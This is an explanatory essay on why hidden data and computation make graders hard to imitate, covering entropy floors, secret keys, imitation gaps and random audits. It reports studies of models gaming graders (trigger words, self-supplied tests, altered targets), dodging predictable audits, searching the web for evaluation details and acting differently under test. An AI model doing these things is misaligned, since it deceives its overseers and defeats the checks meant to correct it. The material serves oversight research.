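# Information-theoretic and computational barriers to imitating an evaluator

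## What does it mean to imitate an evaluator that has hidden data?

An evaluator, or grader, is a person, program or model that issues a verdict on a response to some task. An imitator is a learned system that predicts or reproduces those verdicts. Both are common in AI development, where people, test programs and other models grade a language model's output, and learned systems, sometimes including the graded model, come to predict the grades. The evaluator often uses data that the imitator does not see, such as a stored answer or a measurement taken later. The imitator can then fail because it lacks the data needed to determine the verdict, which no amount of computation would fix, or because it has enough data but too little computing power to derive the verdict from it. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, covers the first problem, and complexity theory,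 the study of the resources that computations require, covers the second.

Suppose a chemistry teacher hands each student a bottle of acid and asks for its concentration. The students measure it by titration (adding a base drop by drop until it neutralises the acid) and write up the result. The teacher accepts a report if its answer is within two per cent of a figure in the teacher's notebook, and otherwise rejects it. A classmate reads the reports and tries to guess the verdicts. Each verdict is V = f(x, z), where V is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, x is the visible input (the assignment and the report), z is the hidden data (the figure in the notebook), and f is the two-per-cent rule. The classmate may know f exactly and still guess wrong because they can't see z.

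The classmate can still predict something from the report alone, because reports with three runs that agree closely pass more often than reports with one hurried run. Let p(x), the verdict probability, be the chance that the teacher accepts report x, averaged over the figures that the notebook might contain. The classmate can learn p(x) from experience without opening the notebook, and p(x) is very useful to a student who only wants to hand in something that will probably pass. Predicting every mark correctly is harder, and how close anyone can come depends on how much z adds to x.

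### Who does the imitating

A reward model is the most deliberate imitator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and then they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, who could never rate so many answers themselves. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it assigns a value to any combination of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), whether or not the result makes sense to a person. Too much reinforcement learning can therefore lead the language model to write nonsense that scores highly. Developers limit this with a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move further from those it produced before reinforcement learning.

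A model in training can also pick up its grader's standards directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small example from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Each prompt contains a table that turns the digit 1 or 2 into a pair of digits, and a row of six digits to convert, so the right answer is a single string of twelve digits. The program checks only the last pair. Of the 4,096 possible strings, 1,024 end in the right pair and earn the same reward, though only one is fully correct. Training on that reward alone therefore doesn't favour the correct string over the other 1,023. This grader has no hidden data, since anyone who can apply the table in the prompt can work out the last pair. A model can exploit it without containing anything recognisable as a prediction of the verdict, because training only has to make the responses that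 pass more common.

A model can also imitate its evaluator in a less obvious way, by answering questions as the evaluator would. Suppose people ask a model what happened in a building overnight and rate its answers after watching the security footage. A model that reports what happened earns good ratings. So does an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the people will believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two models' answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases the evaluation simulator earns better ratings.

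This matters for safety because a model that can reproduce a grader's judgement well enough can optimise against it, finding responses that pass without the work the evaluator meant to reward. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk that AI systems take over within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on the lectures, connects the warning to grading. It says that training rewards a high score rather than real help, and that AI systems are learning to game the process as they grow more complex. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations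 of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Hidden data seems like an obvious way to build a better grader. If the model can't predict which wrong answers will pass, a right answer may be its easiest way to get a good grade. The kind of hidden data determines how much the model can't predict, and for how long.

### Three graders

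Take three graders, each of which accepts or rejects.

The coin grader waits until a response arrives, then flips a fair coin and accepts on heads. A grader that checks a forecast of tomorrow's rain against tomorrow's rain gauge is similar, because the reading that decides the verdict does not exist when the forecaster writes. A weather map can help an imitator predict the rain, but nothing can help it predict the coin flip.

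The answer-key grader picks two large primes at random, multiplies them and publishes the product N, a number of some six hundred digits. The task is to say whether the middle digit of the smaller prime is odd or even. The grader has kept the primes and simply looks. (The wording of the task matters. If it asked for the primes themselves, anyone could check a response by multiplying, and even an imitator with no hope of finding the primes could predict the verdict.)

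The secret-key grader draws a random 128-bit string once and keeps it as its key. For each response, it applies a pseudorandom function to the key and the response, and accepts if the output is 1. The function is public, but without the key no efficient test can tell its outputs from coin flips. This grader is also a simplified example, and a more sensible one would use the output to choose which few steps of a long answer to check.

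An observer with pen and paper who watched each grader for an afternoon would see both accept about half the responses in no discernible pattern, provided that the secret-key grader was never given the same response twice. The observer would fail to find a pattern for a different reason in each case.

### Missing information

Information theorists measure what the observer lacks by conditional entropy, written H(V | x). It is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no digits, that someone who already knows x would still need in order to learn V. For a particular x with verdict probability p, the amount is

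−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and H(V | x) averages this over the responses that come in. For the coin grader p is one half and the formula gives exactly 1 bit, the most that an accept-or-reject verdict can carry. Knowing the response has not helped at all. If the chemistry teacher accepts nine in ten of the careful reports, p is 0.9 and the formula gives about 0.47 bits. Roughly speaking, a clerk who wanted to record the marks of a thousand such reports could do it in some 470 digits instead of a thousand, because most of the marks are the expected ones. The quantity falls to zero exactly when x fixes the verdict.

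This measure is zero for the answer-key grader. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the public number N determines the middle digit of the smaller prime. By this measure an imitator has everything it needs, which seems the wrong conclusion when N has six hundred digits and is very hard to factor.

Conditional entropy is defined as if the imitator knew all the consequences of what it has seen, however much computation is needed to derive them. Philosophers call the same problem in theories of knowledge logical omniscience: a simple theory implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all its theorems. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) lists this among the philosophical problems on which complexity theory offers a new perspective. He argues against the view that once we know something is computable,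 how efficiently it can be computed is a merely practical question. A verdict may be unpredictable to an imitator simply because computing it from what the imitator has seen would take too long.

### Missing computation

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For an input of 100 symbols, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps, or one million, in a thousandth of a second, but would take about forty trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

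This definition of efficiency describes how running time grows with input length, so it fits practice only loosely. A method that takes n²⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless, and an exponential method may work well on short inputs. A proof that no efficient method exists therefore wouldn't show how well a grader is protected at the input lengths used in practice.

The general number field sieve, a standard method for factoring large numbers, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*. An imitator that runs the sieve on an ordinary computer would therefore have great difficulty factoring a six-hundred-digit number, but a faster method may exist. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof would also show that NP is strictly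 larger than P. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed proof of a "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that NP is strictly larger than P as a conjecture, one that many regard as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If the conjecture is false, factoring has an efficient method and the answer-key grader can be imitated efficiently. If it is true, factoring might still be easy. The difficulty of imitating the coin grader does not depend on factoring or on the conjecture.

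### Why the secret key fits neither description

To someone who has seen no verdicts, the secret-key grader looks like the coin grader. The key appears nowhere in the task or the response, so a verdict carries about one bit of information. Even a computer with unlimited power, shown a single response, could do no better than guess the verdict.

But the key stays the same from one verdict to the next, and each verdict on a new response rules out about half of the keys that were still possible. There are 2¹²⁸ keys at the start, so after two hundred verdicts, almost surely, only the true one remains. The imitator's records then determine every future verdict, and the only barrier left is the computation needed to find the key.

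The relevant distinction comes from cryptography. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) called a cipher unconditionally secure if it resists attack no matter how much computation the attacker uses, and computationally secure if it is protected only by the amount of computation an attack would take. They attributed unconditional security to ambiguity. If each letter stands for some other letter, the three-letter cryptogram XMD might mean "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of computation can determine which. A computationally secure cryptogram, by contrast, contains enough information to determine both the message and the key uniquely. The only unconditionally secure system in common use was the one-time pad, which needs a fresh random key as long as the message. They considered this impractical for most purposes.

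Diffie and Hellman's account of attacks applies to grading almost unchanged. They assumed that the opponent knows the general system and lacks only the key, which here means an imitator that knows f and lacks z. In a known-plaintext attack, the opponent has many messages and their encrypted forms, much as an imitator might have a log of past responses and verdicts. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the opponent chooses the messages and sees how each is encrypted. A model in training is in nearly the same position, since it writes the responses and receives a reward for each. One of their examples is a keyed grader. A military radar sends a challenge to an approaching aircraft, the aircraft encrypts it and returns it, and the radar classes the aircraft as friendly if the reply matches. Enemy analysts could send their own challenges to aircraft over their territory and study the replies for clues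 to the key. Imitating an evaluator is the same problem as codebreaking, which Diffie and Hellman called "a system identification problem", meaning that the codebreaker has to work out an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. The cryptographer's aim is to make that difficult.

### What counts as an input

The secret-key grader shows that the type of barrier depends on everything the imitator has, not just the visible input x. Let D be everything else it has: its training data, the past verdicts it has seen and whatever its tools can fetch. An information-theoretic barrier exists when H(V | x, D) is greater than zero, so some uncertainty about the verdict V remains however long the imitator computes. A computational barrier exists when x and D together determine the verdict, so that H(V | x, D) is zero or very close to it, but deriving the verdict takes too much computation.

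| Grader | Hidden data | Uncertainty given x alone | Uncertainty given x and 200 past verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A new flip for each verdict | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Answer key | The two prime factors of N | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Secret key | One 128-bit string, reused | About 1 bit | About 0 bits |

The coin is a fresh secret, meaning hidden data that the grader draws anew for each verdict, independently of everything the imitator has seen. The key is a fixed secret, which the grader reuses. The key's row is the only one in which the entries for uncertainty change.

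Most real graders are hard to imitate for both information-theoretic and computational reasons. The classmate can't see the chemistry teacher's notebook, but the raw readings in a good report may narrow down the concentration further than the classmate has the patience to calculate. Part of the classmate's uncertainty then comes from missing information and part from unfinished calculations. If the teacher fills every bottle from the same flask all year, the concentration in the notebook stays the same. The marks on old reports show which answers passed, so by spring a diligent classmate hardly needs the notebook.

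Training data can remove a barrier before grading starts. An answer key once posted on a public web page may be in a model's training data, and it is then no longer hidden from that model, even if the prompt omits it. Tools widen D further, because a model that can search the web or run code can look for z. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's account of models under test at OpenAI that went onto the open internet to learn more about how their evaluators were judging them. Such a search might find a stored answer or a badly guarded key, but it could not find the result of a coin flip that the grader has yet to make.

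## How accurate can an imitator be when the data is truly absent, and does that stop it?

An imitator that searches everything it can reach and still doesn't find z has to guess, though it may guess well. Every imitator of the coin grader is right half the time, but most hidden data is more predictable than a coin. To keep the formulas short, x now stands for everything the imitator has, including its training data and any past verdicts. The accuracy the imitator can still reach depends only on the verdict probability p(x).

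### Limits that computing cannot lower

Take a single response with verdict probability p. An imitator that has to name a verdict is wrong with probability 1 − p if it says "accept" and with probability p if it says "reject". It does best to name the likelier verdict, and is then wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. Guessing at random in the right proportions does worse. At p = 0.8, an imitator that says "accept" 80 per cent of the time is wrong with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while one that always says "accept" is wrong with probability 0.20. Over all the responses that come in, the lowest possible error rate is

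E[min(p, 1 − p)],

where E stands for the average.

An imitator can instead state a probability q that the grader will accept. One common score for such a forecast is its squared error, (V − q)², where V is 1 or 0. Its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The imitator controls only the second term, which vanishes when q = p. The floor for squared error is therefore E[p(1 − p)].

Log loss is a harsher score. It charges −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave to the verdict that actually came, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong costs a great deal. Its expected value is the entropy of the verdict plus a penalty for the mismatch between q and p, and that penalty is zero only when q = p. The floor is the conditional entropy H(V | X). (The capitals mark quantities that vary from case to case.)

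The same number measures how much the evaluator gets from its hidden data. The mutual information I(V; Z | X) is the amount by which learning z reduces the uncertainty about the verdict, for someone who already knows x:

I(V; Z | X) = H(V | X) − H(V | X, Z).

If x and z together fix the verdict, the last term is zero and the floor equals the mutual information. Every bit that the best imitator is missing is then a bit that z supplies. (For a moody evaluator, whose verdict varies even when x and z stay the same, the floor is higher than that.)

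Suppose a workshop rebuilds gearboxes. An inspector X-rays each one and rejects the 20 per cent whose film shows a crack. A clerk who sees only the outside tries to predict the verdicts. All the gearboxes look alike to the clerk, so p is 0.8 every time. The clerk should always predict "accept", and will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

Now the workshop adds a warning light to its test bench. The light comes on for 20 per cent of the gearboxes. Of those, 80 per cent have a crack, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The overall share of cracked gearboxes is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. The clerk now says "reject" when the light is on and "accept" when it is off, and is wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 of cases.

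| What the clerk sees | Lowest error rate | Lowest squared error | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| Outside and warning light | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 bits |
| Outside and X-ray film | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A faster computer would not help the clerk in either of the first two rows. A better light would.

New information can be useful without lowering the error rate, so measuring accuracy alone can miss it. Suppose a cheaper light comes on for a third of the gearboxes, and 40 per cent of those have cracks, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. "Accept" is still the better guess in both cases, so the clerk's error rate stays at 0.20, the same as without the light. But the log loss falls from 0.72 to 0.64 bits, and a workshop that sent in only gearboxes with the light off would see its pass rate rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

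### The best imitator averages the hidden data out

All three scores give an imitator the same target, p(x), which averages over the hidden data. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the corresponding result for imitation learning, where a student model learns to copy a teacher's actions, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. If the teacher uses data that the student lacks, the student that copies best takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across situations that look the same to the student. They call the difference between the teacher's and student's behaviour the imitation gap.

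The lighthouse example shows how much this can slow a student down. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, N squares from either end, and has to reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only i squares in each direction. From the middle, the student sees the teacher go left half the time and right half the time for no visible reason, so the closest imitation is to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. With N = 20 and i = 1, this random walk takes 361 steps on average to bring an end into view. It would be much faster to pick a direction and keep to it for 19 steps, turning back if the goal isn't there, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to search.

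In a two-dimensional version of the task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see, and trained 25 students for each combination. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw no further than they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, though the largest gaps were not consistently the worst. In another of their tasks, one door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code, but one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. With four doors, the student's best imitation of the teacher is to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, which gives −2/3 on average, though the student could get 1 by learning the code. Weihs and colleagues achieved a reward of 1 with a method that copies the teacher only where the student can reproduce the teacher's choices, and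 otherwise learns from reward.

An imitator may also be able to get the missing information in ways that the evaluator's record never shows. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The expert knows where the tiger is and opens the right door at once. An agent without that knowledge could listen at the doors for a small penalty, but no demonstration includes any listening. A copy of the expert therefore opens a door at random and meets the tiger half the time. The floors hold for a given x, but an imitator that can act may be able to add information to x, as the gearbox clerk could by buying an X-ray machine.

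Reward models average over hidden data too, though the kind of average depends on the training method. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the expected rating. Most RLHF instead uses comparisons between pairs of responses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method then ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that it beats another response. This ranking ignores how strongly people feel. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80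 per cent of users are well off and lose one unit of satisfaction from seeing it, while the other 20 per cent gain ten units. Showing it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but four comparisons in five go against it, so the reward model learns to rank it lower.

### Copying the average can be enough

The lighthouse student performs badly because where it should go depends on the hidden data. Hidden data can also influence an expert's choices without affecting the result, and then an imitator that averages over it does as well as the expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when this happens in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*.

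"Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders" gives the example of a model that learns to drive from drone footage of motorway traffic. The drones record each car's speed and position, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. In the simplest version of the example, every variable is 0 or 1 and the driver always earns a reward of 1. A model that accelerates exactly as often as the driver did in the same recorded circumstances earns 0.5 on average.

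Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Delete the arrows that lead out of the expert's action, so that the action no longer affects anything. Some association between the action and the outcome may remain, because they share causes. A diagram guarantees that the imitator can match the expert's performance if and only if the imitator can see a set of variables that accounts for all of the remaining association. The motorway diagram fails the test because the hidden tail light affects both what the driver does and how well it turns out. If the light affected only what the driver does, the copy would perform as well as the driver, even though it would often mispredict what the driver was about to do. (The test uses the diagram alone. Zhang and colleagues also show that, where the diagram gives no guarantee, the actual frequencies in the data sometimes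 still make imitation possible.)

A limit on how accurately an imitator can predict individual verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how well it performs the task it uses those predictions for.

### Nobody without the hidden data can expose the imitator

Suppose the clerk loses the inspection log and forges a new one, writing "reject" with probability 0.05 for each gearbox with the light off and 0.80 for each one with the light on. The forged log comes from the same probability distribution as the real one, so anyone who knows which lights were on but has not seen the X-ray films cannot tell the two logs apart, however long they study them. A person with the films would find 14 per cent of the forged entries wrong, which is twice the squared-error floor.

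The clerk could have made fewer mistakes by writing "reject" whenever the light was on and "accept" whenever it was off. Only 8 per cent of the entries would then be wrong, but the forgery would be obvious, because a real log includes some rejected gearboxes with the light off. Making the fewest errors and escaping detection call for different forgeries. (A model that answers questions could likewise randomise its answers to avoid giving itself away.)

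*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a standard for predictors. The predictor assigns each case a probability, and a coin tossed with that probability produces a simulated outcome. A test receives a case with either its real outcome or the simulated one, and returns yes or no. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given collection of tests and a tolerance ε, if each test's probability of returning yes differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes. The true conditional probability, p(x) here, passes every such test with ε = 0. The paper specifies that the tests receive only the same description of each case as the predictor, a condition that a person holding the X-ray films breaks.

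An imitator may need even less than p(x). Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that checks a program's predictions of five-year survival. The board may see only patients' files and outcomes, or it may also see the program's predictions for those patients. It may also be able to query the program about other patients, or read its code. When the board has only files, outcomes and predictions, a fairly small predictor can pass every test of a given size, however complicated the process that determines survival. This roughly means the predictor is calibrated within every group of patients that the tests can pick out, so among those given a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent survive. Such a predictor can still be far from the true probabilities. If half the patients were certain to survive and half certain to die, and no efficient test could distinguish them, a program that predicted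 50 per cent for everybody would pass. If the board can query the program, passing can require much more computation, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

This is mostly good news for developers who use a reward model in place of human raters, since they want the model to be well calibrated. It would disappoint someone who hoped that hidden data would make imitators easy to spot.

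### A model that seeks good grades needs only the expected verdict

The main objection to relying on hidden data is that a model in training only has to find responses that usually pass, not predict each verdict. The expected verdict on a response is p(x), so the model can look for the response with the highest p(x) without knowing anything about the z that will decide any particular case. The workshop that sends in only gearboxes with the light off passes 95 per cent of inspections without knowing which gearboxes are cracked.

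Reinforcement learning does this averaging automatically. In a simple version, each update pushes the model towards the response it has just given, in proportion to the reward. The size of the push varies with z, but the average push is proportional to p(x), so the hidden data makes training noisier without changing its average direction.

Noise in a grader's rewards can have little effect on how well a model learns from them. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), describes work by Lv and colleagues in which a grader reversed its rewards on 40 per cent of mathematics questions. Someone who knew the right answers but not which questions were affected would have mispredicted at least 40 per cent of the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.85 per cent with a clean grader. It learned nothing when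 half the rewards were reversed. Not every model tolerates as much noise, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent.

The theory behind these results is short. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which a grader accepts wrong responses and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the errors depend on nothing else about the response, the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses shrinks by the factor

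J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When both error rates are 0.4, J is 0.2. Learning slows, but right answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones. At J = 0 the average reward is the same for both, and below zero it is higher for wrong answers, so training pushes the model toward them.

Lv and colleagues' model was learning something useful, but the same arithmetic applies when the easiest way to pass is to cheat. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues, whose grader wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, at random, the model did not adopt it. Hiding which cheats would work did protect this grader, because the model could already solve most of the problems honestly, so an honest answer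 had a higher expected grade than a cheat. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of a grader's errors on training depends on how they are distributed over the responses the model can produce, so the average error rate is a poor guide to that effect.

### Random audits

An audit is a more thorough check that the grader makes on only some responses. Suppose that cheating gains g if no audit follows, compared with honest work, and costs L if an audit catches it. If the grader audits a share q of responses at random, and an audit always catches a cheat, the expected profit from cheating is

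(1 − q)g − qL.

This is negative when q is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 9 the threshold is 10 per cent. A model that knows the audit rate exactly, and has computed p(x) for every response it might give, will still do better by working honestly. (If an audit catches only half of the cheats, the grader has to audit twice as often.)

The objection is right that a model can optimise the expected verdict, but doing so need not involve cheating. A grader that audits everything is perfectly predictable and deters cheating at least as well as one that audits at random, so unpredictability is not valuable in itself. Random selection is useful because it gives the same deterrence with a tenth of the audits.

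Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, take this calculation from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime as a weighing of gains against expected punishment. They use a model's "incentives" only as shorthand for which behaviours training makes more likely. They also describe a problem that arises when the auditor is a model that learns from rewards. Heavier penalties reduce cheating, so auditing seldom finds anything and stops being worth the effort. At their model's equilibrium, doubling the penalty halves the rate of auditing and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged. Using a random number generator to choose which responses to audit avoids this problem, because the audit rate stays fixed however rarely an audit finds anything.

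The threshold fits experiments fairly well, including some that at first look like failures. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming and arithmetic tasks where a weak check is easy to fool. On LeetCode programming problems, a model could supply its own testing function, which the grader then ran. Auditing a random third of the passing answers did not stop this cheating, and late in training around half of all responses were cheats. An answer that passed earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a cheat caught by an audit −2.5. On a problem the model can't solve, cheating therefore earns 3 more than an honest failure if it isn't caught and 3 less if it is, so the formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent, well above the audit rate.

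| Task and method in Li and colleagues' experiments | Reward for a caught cheat | Share of passing answers audited | Threshold by the formula | Did cheating fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, random answers | −2.5 | 33% | 50% | No |
| Countdown-Code, random groups of answers | −0.8 | 28% | 50% | No |
| Countdown-Code, random answers with a larger penalty | −5.94 | 28% | 14% | Yes |

Countdown-Code is the arithmetic task in which a model could change the target number to match its answer. The larger penalty worked there, but the models ended up 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with a more selective auditing rule, because rare, huge penalties made the updates erratic. Some training methods also effectively cap the penalty. If a method rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers, as many do, no answer can score below about −2.5,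 however large a penalty the developers set.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the trade-off between frequent audits and heavy fines. They trained a small language model against a learned reward model and checked a random share of its responses with better reward models, fining any response whose original score was too high. The audit rate times the size of the fine was the same in every audited run, so Becker's model predicts equal deterrence. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 66.6 per cent of comparisons when training included no audits, 67.2 per cent with a 2 per cent audit rate and a heavy fine, and 71.4 per cent with a 20 per cent rate and a light fine. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few enormous fines dominate the updates when audits are rare. In a much smaller experiment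 in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, auditing all, half or a quarter of the accepted responses increased correct answers and reduced cheating in each case.

A developer who relies on the formula should therefore leave a wide margin above the threshold, probably by auditing more often rather than raising the penalty. It is not known whether results from models of this size carry over to the largest ones.

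### Audits that the model can see coming

The calculation assumes that the model can't predict which responses the grader is more likely to audit. If it could predict which ones the grader will audit, it would work honestly on those and cheat on the rest.

The gearbox figures show how partial knowledge can defeat an audit scheme. Suppose the grader audits 20 per cent of responses, twice the break-even rate when g = 1 and L = 9. Cheating on every response then loses 1.0 per response on average. Now suppose that a fifth of the tasks have a feature that predicts audits, as the warning light predicted cracks. The grader audits 80 per cent of the tasks with the feature and only 5 per cent of the others. Cheating on a task without the feature gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. To maximise its average gain, the model should cheat on four fifths of its tasks, although the overall audit rate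 has not changed and the model still can't tell for sure when an audit is coming.

The deterrence condition therefore has to hold for each x where cheating is possible. At each such x, the chance of an audit given everything the model can see, q(x), has to exceed g/(g + L). An average audit rate above this threshold or a large average entropy is not enough.

The same problem arises when developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) models an agent that infers from a series of observations whether it is in an evaluation or in real use, and acts accordingly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds how far its behaviour can differ between the two, because the agent's action cannot carry more information about which situation it is in than its observations do. The agent must therefore behave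 the same way in both if the observations carry no such information. If they carry some, the bound allows some difference but does not show that any given model will behave differently. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies the benefits of hiding whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty may lead a misaligned agent to reveal itself in a test, and may also make it behave well in real tasks in case they are tests.

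A little evidence suggests that models learn to avoid audits they can anticipate. In some runs, Wang and colleagues audited a response whenever two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a fixed amount. They then looked for an excess of responses just below that limit, as economists look for an excess of taxpayers reporting incomes just below a tax threshold. They found 3.7 per cent more responses there than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 per cent more when audits were random. The difference could be due to chance, and the share of responses that triggered an audit rose during training, so the model was not evading the rule on a large scale.

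Li and colleagues' more selective rule is also partly predictable. They had the model write several answers to each problem and audited the problems with the fewest passing answers first, because an undetected cheat gets the strongest reinforcement there. When they penalized caught cheats, this rule drove cheating close to zero on LeetCode within about ten steps and used roughly half as many audits as random selection. When they only scored a caught cheat as a failure, cheating spread to problems the rule did not reach. A grader can keep its audits unpredictable by choosing them at random after the response is final.

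### The hidden data has to bear on the work

One student does a titration and another makes up the readings, but their reports look the same. If the teacher accepts the honest report with probability a and the invented one with probability b, doing the experiment raises a student's chance of passing by a − b. Hidden data improves the teacher's grading only if it increases this difference.

The coin grader has the highest error floor that an accept-or-reject grader can have, but its a − b is zero. Adding randomness to a good grader makes the imitator's predictions worse, but it also weakens the case for honest work. If a grader that always judges correctly starts to reverse 40 per cent of its verdicts at random, the uncertainty about its verdict on a known cheat rises from zero to 0.97 bits, while a − b, which is Gupta and Joshi's factor J, drops from 1 to 0.2.

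Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which this problem goes away. If the grade is an estimate of a response's true value that is efficient relative to the agent that produced the response, maximising the expected grade also maximises the true value. This condition can fail because the agent may know things about its response that the response doesn't show, such as that it invented a reading. A grader without access to such facts, directly or through z, has to give the honest and the invented report the same chance of a good grade, however unpredictable its verdicts are. *Informed oversight* adds that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

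Two teachers who each roll a die for every lab report illustrate the difference. On a six, the first fails the student, while the second titrates the acid again and fails the student only if the reported figure is wrong. Whether a six comes up is equally hard to predict in both cases, with 0.65 bits of entropy per roll. The first teacher fails honest and dishonest students at the same rate, so students have no reason to do the titration. Under the second, a student who invents the readings loses on average if the loss from being caught is more than five times the gain from getting away with it.

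## How can a verdict be fixed by the inputs and still be unpredictable?

When the visible input determines the verdict, every error floor is zero, but an imitator with limited time may still do no better than chance. The standard example comes from number theory, and a small version is easy to work by hand.

### Squares modulo 21

A grader picks two primes, publishes their product N and keeps the primes secret. Each task is a number r that shares no factor with N. The grader accepts r if it is a square modulo N, meaning that some whole number's square leaves the remainder r when divided by N. Deciding whether a number is a square in this sense is the quadratic residuosity problem.

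Let N be 21, or 3 × 7. The grader accepts 4 because it is a square, 2² = 4. It rejects 5 because squaring the twelve numbers below 21 that have no factor in common with 21, then dividing by 21, leaves only the remainders 1, 4 and 16.

Squaring every candidate is impractical when N is large, but the grader can instead test r against each prime factor of N. A number is a square modulo 21 exactly when it is a square modulo both 3 and 7. Dividing 4 by 3 and by 7 leaves 1 and 4, which are both squares. Dividing 5 by them leaves 2 and 5, and neither is a square. For a large prime p, the grader can use Euler's rule, which is to raise r to the power (p − 1)/2 and divide by p. The remainder is 1 if r is a square and p − 1 if it isn't. With r = 5 and p = 7, this gives 5³ = 125, which leaves 6 when divided by 7, so 5 is not a square modulo 7. A laptop can do the same calculation for a 300-digit prime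 in a fraction of a second.

An imitator that doesn't know the primes can run one useful test, which is to compute the Jacobi symbol of r. This symbol is the product of two scores, one for each prime, where the score is +1 if r is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it is not. Although the definition uses the primes, anyone can compute the symbol from r and N alone, by a method much like Euclid's for finding common factors. A symbol of −1 means that r fails for exactly one of the primes, so the imitator can safely predict a rejection. A symbol of +1 means that r either passes for both or fails for both, and the imitator can't tell which from the symbol.

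| r | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Jacobi symbol | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16 | Square | Square | +1 | Accept |
| 5, 17, 20 | Not a square | Not a square | +1 | Reject |
| 10, 13, 19 | Square | Not a square | −1 | Reject |
| 2, 8, 11 | Not a square | Square | −1 | Reject |

If the grader uses only numbers with a symbol of +1, exactly half of them are squares, and the public test doesn't help predict the verdict. As with the answer-key grader, H(V | X) is still 0, because N determines its factors and the factors determine the verdict. Yet when N has six hundred digits and the primes are well chosen, no published method that is faster than factoring N predicts these verdicts noticeably better than a coin flip.

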